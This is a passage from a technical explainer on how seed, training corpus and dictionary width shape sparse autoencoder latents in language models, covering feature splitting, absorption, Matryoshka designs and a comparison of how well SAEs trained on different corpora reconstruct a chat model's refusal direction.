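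An unmatched latent can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description predicted which of 200 passages would activate it. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and latents shared by more seeds tended to score higher. But one latent with almost no counterpart under the second seed scored 0.865. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

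The other two unmatched latents in their list of examples also involve legal text, such as words typical of disclaimers, licences and court documents. Three examples chosen for their high scores can't establish a pattern, but they do suggest how seed and corpus might interact. The Pile's court opinions are formulaic, and may contain more describable regularities than the dictionary has room for. The corpus would then determine which latents are available, and the seed would determine which of them the dictionary includes.

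### Different latents in the same subspace

Latents that fail to match one by one may still represent the same information together. Suppose one dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1)$$

Another has three latents in the same space:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These are also at right angles to each other and have length one. The two sets span the same space, but the highest similarity between any latent in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, though all three would at 0.65.

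Gerasimov and colleagues argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that much seed instability is of this kind. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, latents that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across runs. The instability would then come from ambiguity in how to divide up a subspace, not from noise.

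A reproducible subspace would help someone who wants to know what information a layer contains. It would help less with monitoring a single latent, since the next training run could place that latent elsewhere. The features can therefore be redrawn even when the corpus stays the same. A latent can have a clear description, such as the one about Supreme Court citations, and still contribute little to reconstruction, because it can fire on a recognisable set of texts while adding very little to each activation.

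### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh and colleagues used one corpus, FineWeb, and varied how many activations they trained on. They trained four SAE designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a variant of BatchTopK with nested dictionaries) on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The smaller runs used random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and the reference run used 500 million.

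Reconstruction needed little training data. Across the BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered averaged only 0.7 percentage points higher in the reference runs than in the runs with 5 million tokens, and 0.2 points higher than in those with 50 million. Many other scores didn't rise steadily with more data. On a test of how well a single latent identifies a known concept, one BatchTopK dictionary for Qwen3-8B scored 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.669 with 500 million.

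The latents took much longer to stabilize. The table shows the percentage of latents that each smaller run shared with its reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
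| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well but have very few latents in common. A good reconstruction score is weak evidence that any particular latent would reappear if the dictionary were refitted.

At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings for the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK dictionary still gave 67% of latents the same partner. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as an early form of agreement, in which a recognisable counterpart emerges before its direction settles. But the correspondence can be loose. In one of their example pairs, from a ReLU dictionary and with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical vocabulary, while its partner in the reference responded to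 mathematical expressions, code and lists.

Shared initial weights may also explain part of the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. This would be an unlikely coincidence between independently initialised SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, so the runs probably began with the same random weights and some latents stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar effect in a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because its SAEs all had the same seed. If the smaller runs and the reference had the same seed, runs with different seeds would probably match even less than the table shows.

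It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would fill about 2,400 batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference run. Both statements can be true only if the low-data runs used much smaller batches. If those runs took fewer steps instead, their latents had less time to move towards the reference. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases agreement, but their longer runs also used more tokens.

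The figures for 50 million tokens don't have an obvious ceiling for comparison either. A match of 29% would be poor if two runs on 500 million tokens shared 90% of their latents, but good if they shared 35%. The theorem by Ghosh and colleagues implies that agreement approaches 100% with unlimited data, but only if training always finds the single best dictionary, which the seed experiments suggest it doesn't.

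### Selecting activations for diversity

Researchers can also change the mix of activations without changing the corpus. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected. Random sampling preserves the frequencies in the text, while farthest-point sampling gives more weight to unusual activations and less to near-duplicates.

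Random sampling gave better reconstruction, while farthest-point sampling produced latents with more accurate automatic descriptions in 79% of the matched comparisons. For one BatchTopK dictionary for Qwen3-8B trained on 5 million tokens, loss recovered was 98.4% with random sampling and 96.8% with farthest-point sampling, and the description scores were 0.852 and 0.878 respectively.

The loss in reconstruction is expected from the frequency argument. When a sample contains fewer ordinary activations, they count for less in the SAE's training loss, and the test text produces mostly ordinary activations. The higher description scores are harder to interpret. The second dictionary also had a lower L0 on the test text, 63 instead of 86, and latents that fire less often may be easier to describe regardless of what they represent. The scores also don't show which latents changed, so they are weak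 evidence about whether a more diverse sample gives a more faithful picture of the model.

### Changing the corpus

Peng and colleagues predicted that dictionaries trained on different text share latents, and tested this on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models produce one vector for a whole text, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream of a model that predicts tokens one at a time.

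Each model's SAEs had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per text. They were trained on five corpora drawn from 13 datasets, mostly of questions, answers and reference passages.

| Corpus | Contents | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| full | All 13 datasets, including a large multilingual one | 89.8 million |
| wiki | The six datasets that use Wikipedia, without the multilingual one | 42.2 million |
| no_wiki | The six datasets that don't use Wikipedia | 20.1 million |
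| rand1 | Six of the same 12 datasets, chosen at random | 37.3 million |
| rand2 | The other six | 24.9 million |

Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair of corpora and the model. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by activation instead of direction, running both dictionaries on the same texts and requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 between the activations of two latents. This gave a similar range, 22% to 61%.

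For comparison, Peng and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the same corpora. This method finds directions at right angles to each other, starting with the one along which the activations vary most. Most pairs of corpora had almost no principal components in common, and no pair shared more than 15%. They conclude that similarity between the corpora alone doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs.

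The conclusion is reasonable, but principal components are a weak baseline for stability, because when activations vary almost equally along two components, a small change in the corpus can rotate both within their shared plane. SAEs could be much more stable than principal components and still depend heavily on the training text. The comparison also doesn't show whether the shared latents are features of the model or regularities common to all these question-and-answer datasets.

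Some of the corpora also overlap. Full contains all the others, and wiki and rand1 share three datasets, which supply 31.3 million of rand1's 37.3 million vectors. The only pairs with no datasets in common are wiki with no_wiki and rand1 with rand2. Rand1 and rand2 contain different mixes of text because Peng and colleagues randomly assigned whole datasets to one or the other. More than half of rand1 comes from a single collection of automatically generated questions and answers, none of which is in rand2.

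They did find the pattern that their recovery principle predicts. For each latent, they measured how often it was strongly active in each of two separate corpora and took the lower of the two frequencies. This minimum was higher for a randomly chosen matched latent than for a randomly chosen unmatched one 84% to 93% of the time, which supports the idea that dictionaries share what occurs often in both corpora. But frequency also helps predict which latents survive a change of seed, at least at the extremes, so part of the pattern might appear without any change of corpus.

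### Separating the corpus from the seed

A fair test of the corpus's effect would train two SAEs with different seeds on each of two corpora, keeping the width, sparsity, amount of data and matching rule the same. If two SAEs trained on the same corpus shared 55% of their latents and two trained on different corpora shared 30%, the corpus would account for a further drop of 25 percentage points. Ideally, the two SAEs trained on the same corpus would also see different documents from it. Paulo and Belrose used the same text in the same order, which isolates the effect of the seed but omits the variation between two samples of a corpus.

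Peng and colleagues measured the effects of the seed and the corpus at different widths. Their seed comparison covers the Gemini model at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not the Nemotron model. If the Gemini result for 16,384 lies between those for the two larger widths, the seed baseline is between 54% and 87%. A match of 26% between two corpora is clearly below that range, so the choice of text has an effect beyond that of the seed. A match of 59% falls within the range, so it may not be below the baseline.

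*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, measured both at the same width. Its author trained TopK dictionaries of 12,288 latents, with 16 active per token, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The corpora were OpenWebText, the Pile, RedPajama (another collection of mostly web text) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories).

| What changed | Matched latents |
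|---|---|
| Only the seed, on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
| Only the seed, on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

Every change of corpus had a larger effect than a change of seed. The share of latents that matched was about 25 percentage points below the baseline even for the two most similar corpora, and almost 50 points below for RedPajama and TinyStories. Changing the sparsity or type of SAE had a smaller effect than changing the corpus, and 33% to 60% of latents still matched.

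These figures may understate the effect of the corpus. The SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama started from the same seed, which would tend to help their latents match. If the seeds had also differed, the latents would probably have matched less.

The study covers only one small model and compares corpora at a single layer. The author matched features by nearest neighbour on decoder directions and acknowledges that this may overestimate similarity, so the 55% is not comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. However, every row of the table uses the same matching rule, so the rule seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between the effects of seed and corpus. The ordering is also plausible, since TinyStories lacks much of the material in web text and all three of its pairings with other corpora come last.

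A dictionary trained on TinyStories was just as reproducible across seeds as one trained on OpenWebText, yet the two dictionaries shared only 15.5% of their latents. Many latents must therefore reappear when the seed changes but not when the corpus does. Agreement between seeds, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign that a latent is real, shows only that the latent isn't an accident of the starting weights. An artefact of the text could be just as stable, because both runs learn from the same repeated phrases.

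A failed match doesn't show that a latent is an artefact of the training text either, since other causes lower the match rate by the same amount. Suppose an SAE trained on TinyStories has a latent for talking animals, and one trained on RedPajama has no match for it. GPT-2 small may have this feature, and the second SAE may have omitted it because talking animals are rare on the web. Or the second SAE may have divided the same content differently, for instance by using one latent for animals and another for dialogue. Or the latent may be an artefact that reflects only the stock phrases of children's stories.

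### Text written by the model itself

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead trains the SAE on text that the model itself generates. Each subject then appears about as often as the model tends to generate text about it, and the corpus is less likely to contain material that the model never learned to handle.

Text generated by the model would still have gaps. A model has to process many things that it seldom writes, such as misspelled words, scanned documents full of errors or a user's attempt to trick it. Features for recognising these inputs could be rare in generated text, so the SAE could omit them, just as an SAE trained on web pages might omit refusals. Researchers also have to choose how to prompt the model and how much randomness to allow in its output, and both choices affect which subjects appear and how often.

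Training on generated text could make dictionaries agree better across seeds if that text were more uniform than web text. Better agreement alone wouldn't show that the latents were closer to the model's features, since an SAE can reliably learn the same regularities of a narrow corpus with every seed. Researchers would also have to check whether the latents still match those from other corpora, and whether changing them affects the model's output as their descriptions predict.

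## Changing dictionary size: feature splitting and absorption

The number of latents in a dictionary also affects what those latents represent, even when the model and the text stay the same. A wider dictionary has latents for rarer things and splits some broad latents into narrower ones. The broad latents that remain can also fail to activate on some of the examples they would be expected to cover. Where these splits and failures occur depends on what the corpus contains and how often.

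### One latent becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the feedforward activations of a one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing files such as email attachments as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

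Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text. The split between letters and digits also matched a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit almost never follows a single-digit token. Accordingly, the digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token. This split therefore seems to reflect something the model uses, as well as a pattern in the text.

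Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing across the three widths and found that latents at one width could both divide and merge to form those at the next, so splitting doesn't always produce a tree.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise clusters of similar ones. The widest dictionary would then be the closest to the model's own features. Another possibility is that the narrowest latents are compounds of a smaller number of simple features, which training creates because using one compound latent is sparser than using several simple ones. In that case, the widest dictionary could be further from the model's own features than a smaller one. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, left open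 whether latents are true features or just a useful abstraction.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so a split alone doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, show both feature splitting and new features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest.

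To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAE's corpus. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a latent was slightly lower than

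$$p^{*} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $M_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that ever fire. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million of these, so the threshold was a little below one token in 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. A dictionary that covers the $M$ most common items would then include items down to a frequency roughly proportional to $1/M$. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an SAE leaves out the features whose omission increases its loss least, as long as the concepts have similar strengths.

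Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They could have missed some, since they examined only the five most active latents on the last token of each name and relied on automatic descriptions of them. A concept without its own latent can also be represented by a combination of others, as New York City could be by latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Still, the dictionary seems to omit some boroughs that the model knows about.

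The frequency result is confounded because the SAE's corpus closely resembled Claude's pretraining text, so a word that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. A rare element might lack a latent because the SAE seldom saw it, or because the model never learned a strong representation of it. A better SAE corpus would fix only the first problem, and Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell how much each one contributes.

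### Trading width for a better corpus

If the SAE's corpus matters, researchers can get a latent for a rare concept by widening the dictionary until the threshold falls below the concept's frequency, or by training on text in which the concept is more common.

Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text. By the rule above, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to include it. If researchers replace 1% of the corpus with specialist text in which the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, its overall frequency rises to about one in a million, and a dictionary with about a million live latents might be enough. Everything in the original text becomes only 1% rarer. Collecting a thousand examples of the concept would also take only a billion tokens of the new corpus, rather than a trillion of the original.

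For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' latents fired on "pone", part of an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicted the full stop that comes next. The latent was active on about one in 5,000 tokens because the Pile contains so many scientific articles, and a dictionary with only 4,096 latents included it. The abbreviation would be much rarer in ordinary web pages, and a dictionary of the same size trained on them would probably use the latent for something else.

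But the exchange is only partial. Specialist text brings its own vocabulary, which competes for the same latents. Extra width also can't replace text that separates concepts which otherwise always appear together. The threshold comes from one model and one kind of corpus, so it might not hold for a very different mixture.

### How a latent stops firing where it should

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrow latents together cover what the broad one did. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. Someone looking for words that start with L could easily find both and combine them.

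Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They compared latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, with linear probes, simple classifiers they trained on labelled activations. One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is high only if a detector rarely fires wrongly (precision) and rarely misses a case (recall). But this latent did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

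A different latent, which fired on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", carried the information about the first letter instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

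The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for "short". Suppose the directions are orthonormal and both features have strength 1. The activation for most S-words then contains $a$, and the activation for "short" contains $a+b$. Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary whose first latent has direction $a$ and whose second has direction $b + \delta a$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). It can reconstruct "short" exactly for any $\delta$:

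$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b+\delta a) = a + b$$

The first latent has activation $1-\delta$ and the second has activation 1. If $p_{ab}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_a$ the share with only the parent, the average sum of activations is

$$p_{ab}(2-\delta) + p_a$$

This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With full absorption, the first latent does not fire on "short", and the penalty is lower with no loss of accuracy. For example, if the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the second direction to be longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the second latent's activation must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to about 0.27.

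Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate where the child was present. The two unrelated features were unaffected. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the same pattern across earlier simulation studies, in which ordinary SAEs find the right directions in favourable conditions but split or absorb features when those features form a hierarchy.

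### The corpus decides where the gaps are

In the formula, the gain from full absorption is $p_{ab}$, the frequency with which the child occurs in the SAE's corpus. If "short" is common there, it gets its own latent, which can absorb the first letter, but if it is very rare, it won't have one and the general latent has to fire on it. A general latent may therefore fail to fire on its most common examples. A latent for insults, for example, could fire on unusual insults but miss the few that are common enough to have their own latents.

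This would also explain one of Chanin and colleagues' main results, that a larger share of tokens was absorbed in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. A wider dictionary has latents for more individual words, so it has more places where absorption can occur. The share was also larger in sparser dictionaries. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the latents for that letter were active, and a single other latent that pointed partly along the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They think this strict definition underestimates absorption.

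The word "short" starts with S in any corpus, but many hierarchies hold only in particular texts. In a corpus of political news, "Kremlin" might always occur in discussions of government. A Kremlin latent could then absorb the direction for politics, and the politics latent would not activate on those articles. Adding travel guides that describe the Kremlin as a building would reduce the benefit of absorption, because the combined latent would wrongly add politics to those descriptions.

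Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without its parent. In another simulation, where this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. In a real dictionary, anyone who counts a latent as active only above some threshold could miss these weaker activations.

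Absorption is a form of redrawing, since the dictionary keeps the information but puts it in a different latent. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix it, because the hierarchy would remain. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) can introduce a different error. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, first-letter latents missed many correct words when L0 was low, but fired on many wrong ones when it was high.

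### Combining dictionaries of different widths

If latents were the basic units of a model's representations, a large enough dictionary should contain every unit, and no latent should break down into smaller parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. All eight were trained on the same corpus, OpenWebText.

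"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already there, and the latents it overlaps with have to be removed. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, it classes a latent as novel if its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

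By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's where this latent was active, compared with 0.48 higher where it was inactive. Adding the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its overall error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues could move from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of overlapping ones, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

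Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several in a smaller one, which suggests that they were compounds. The paper illustrates this with coloured shapes. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square more sparsely by activating just one.

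To look for compounds directly, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split an Albert Einstein latent into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about as wide as the meta-SAE.

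The evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. A shared part may also be a real parent feature that absorption has added to each child. The meta-SAE's results depend on the original text too, because it trains on one direction per latent and that text determined which latents the SAE learned. A corpus with few scientists would have given the meta-SAE fewer examples for learning a "scientist" part.

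Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. When they tested how well single latents identified known properties of text, the best width varied between datasets.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. They arrange the latents in nested groups, for instance the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it. The loss adds up the errors over all the group sizes $m$:

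$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the "starts with S" latent fires on the word "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks only $b$, so the squared error is 1. If absorption stops it from firing, the reconstruction lacks both $a$ and $b$, and the error is 2. The extra error outweighs the small reduction in the sparsity penalty, so training keeps the general latent active.

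Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda tested the design on Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs, and their latents were better for detecting or erasing a concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *SAEBench* likewise found that they did a little worse on the standard measures but much better on tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts, and that this advantage grew with dictionary size.

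The corpus still influences this design, because the first group contains whatever reduces the error most on the training text. A concept that counts as general in one corpus may therefore be in a later group in another. Two latents in the same group can also still absorb from each other.

### Latents that persist and parents that return

Peng and colleagues doubt that SAEs need such a design, since their theory predicts that a wide enough ordinary dictionary contains both parent and child features. They tested this prediction on the two text-embedding models from their corpus comparison, with dictionary widths from 512 to 131,072.

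At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini model's latents and 69.4% of Nemotron's had a match at every larger width. Matching latents by activation instead of direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. This agreement is high, given that changing only the seed at this width left 13% of the Gemini latents without a match. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

They also checked whether single latents could identify known categories at several levels in hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and biological species. Average F1 scores were highest at the two largest widths for every level of each hierarchy. In some cases, a parent feature weakened at intermediate widths and recovered at larger ones. The table shows how often the best latent for the prefix "a" fired on four two-letter prefixes that begin with "a".

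| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each also contained part of the direction for "a". The dictionary with 131,072 latents had specific latents and a general one that fired on nearly everything.

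Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of a parent feature, "pet", and two child features, "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has only one latent for these features, it fires on all pets. If it has two, the best choice is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. If it has three, it can represent the parent and each child separately. On this account, the San Francisco latents in the Claude dictionaries point in similar directions because they all contain the direction of a shared parent. For the "a" prefixes, the median cosine similarity between related latents fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072.

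The limit on active latents also contributed to the dip in the parent's score. In the main experiment, this limit rose from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When the researchers also gave the narrower dictionaries the higher limit, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from a limit that is too strict.

### Why the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Peng and colleagues measure how much of a small dictionary survives in a large one, while Leask and colleagues measure how much of a large dictionary is missing from a small one. Both numbers can be high at once. If 72.6% of 4,096 latents survive in a dictionary of 131,072, those roughly 3,000 latents make up just over 2% of the larger dictionary. The rest could be new features, compounds or text artefacts without changing the 72.6% figure.

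Matching latents by direction can also hide absorption. The "a" latents at widths of 512 and 2,048 both point mostly along the general latent in the widest dictionary, with weights of 0.91 and 0.92. A comparison of directions would probably count them as the same latent, although one fires on 96% of "ab" cases and the other on 24%.

The two sides also make different assumptions about the strength of the parent and child features. Full absorption is exact only if the parent is always at least as strong as the child. Otherwise the child's latent adds too much of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent would need a negative activation to cancel the excess. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be stronger, which rules out exact absorption in their theory. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in a simulation and still found partial absorption. But their SAE had a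 sparsity penalty, which always favors smaller activations, whereas Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which have none.

Finally, Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, while Leask and colleagues used models that predict tokens but didn't test very large dictionaries. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents could still be in the intermediate range where parent features disappear, so these features might return in larger dictionaries even though absorption increases between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

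A decisive test would be to train SAEs on one language model's residual stream at widths from about 4,000 to well over 100,000, with several limits on active latents and several seeds at each width, and then use labelled hierarchies, such as first letters, to measure how often each parent feature's latent fires on examples of each child feature. If Peng and colleagues are right, the gaps in the parent latents' firing should close at large widths once the limit on active latents is high enough, without the loss of precision that Chanin and colleagues found at high L0. If the gaps keep growing with width at every limit, absorption is a lasting problem for ordinary SAEs.

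Repeating the test on a second corpus, with "short" ten times as common and everything else nearly unchanged, would show how much the text contributes to absorption. If the corpus determines where absorption occurs, the "starts with S" latent should stop firing on "short" at a smaller dictionary size than before, while its response to other S-words should stay about the same.

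## One model, two corpora: the refusal direction experiment

Match rates describe a whole dictionary, so they don't show whether changing the corpus has removed the one concept a researcher needs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this for a concept whose direction they could measure separately. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same chat model with identical settings, one on the Pile and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The SAE trained on chat text was much better at representing the refusal direction, which separates the model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones.

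The experiment isolates the effect of the corpus unusually well, but its results come from an interim report on a model with only about half a billion parameters. Later studies of larger models found similar effects, while other work has questioned how well a single direction describes refusal.

### Two dictionaries for one chat model

Kissane and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained the SAEs on residual stream activations at layer 13 of 24, where they had already found an effective refusal direction. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, used the standard ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, and trained on 400 million tokens.

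The researchers put both corpora into the model's chat format, with its turn markers. They presented each Pile document as a user's message, followed by the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The Pile SAE's training data therefore included these markers, but mostly after articles and web pages instead of requests. It probably also contained fewer of them, since many Pile documents are much longer than a typical prompt and reply.

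The table shows the standard scores, averaged over 20 samples of 2,048 tokens.

| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| The Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

On each test text, the SAE trained on the other corpus explained about 6 to 7 percentage points less variance, even though it used more latents. The gaps in loss recovered look smaller because the zero baseline's loss is so high. On the Pile, the chat SAE's output raised the model's prediction loss by 0.616, more than twice the 0.280 for the Pile SAE.

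A much larger difference on a rare concept can barely change averages like these. About 5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are flagged as unsafe, and a prompt and its reply have about 284 tokens together. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests mattered only on the last token of each harmful prompt, it would affect roughly one token in 5,700. An SAE that explained nothing on those tokens would lose less than 0.02 percentage points of explained variance, assuming the variance is spread evenly across tokens.

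### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations has a strong causal effect on whether it refuses. To find this direction in Qwen, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activation $x$ on the last token before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

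$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^{\text{harm}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^{\text{safe}}$$

They then replaced every activation with the SAE's reconstruction and took the same difference. The decoder's constant cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of latent directions:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mu_i\, d_i, \qquad \mu_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{harm}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{safe}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on each set of instructions. If a latent averages 2.0 on harmful instructions and 0.5 on harmless ones, its coefficient is 1.5. A latent with the same average on both sets has a coefficient of zero, however high that average is.

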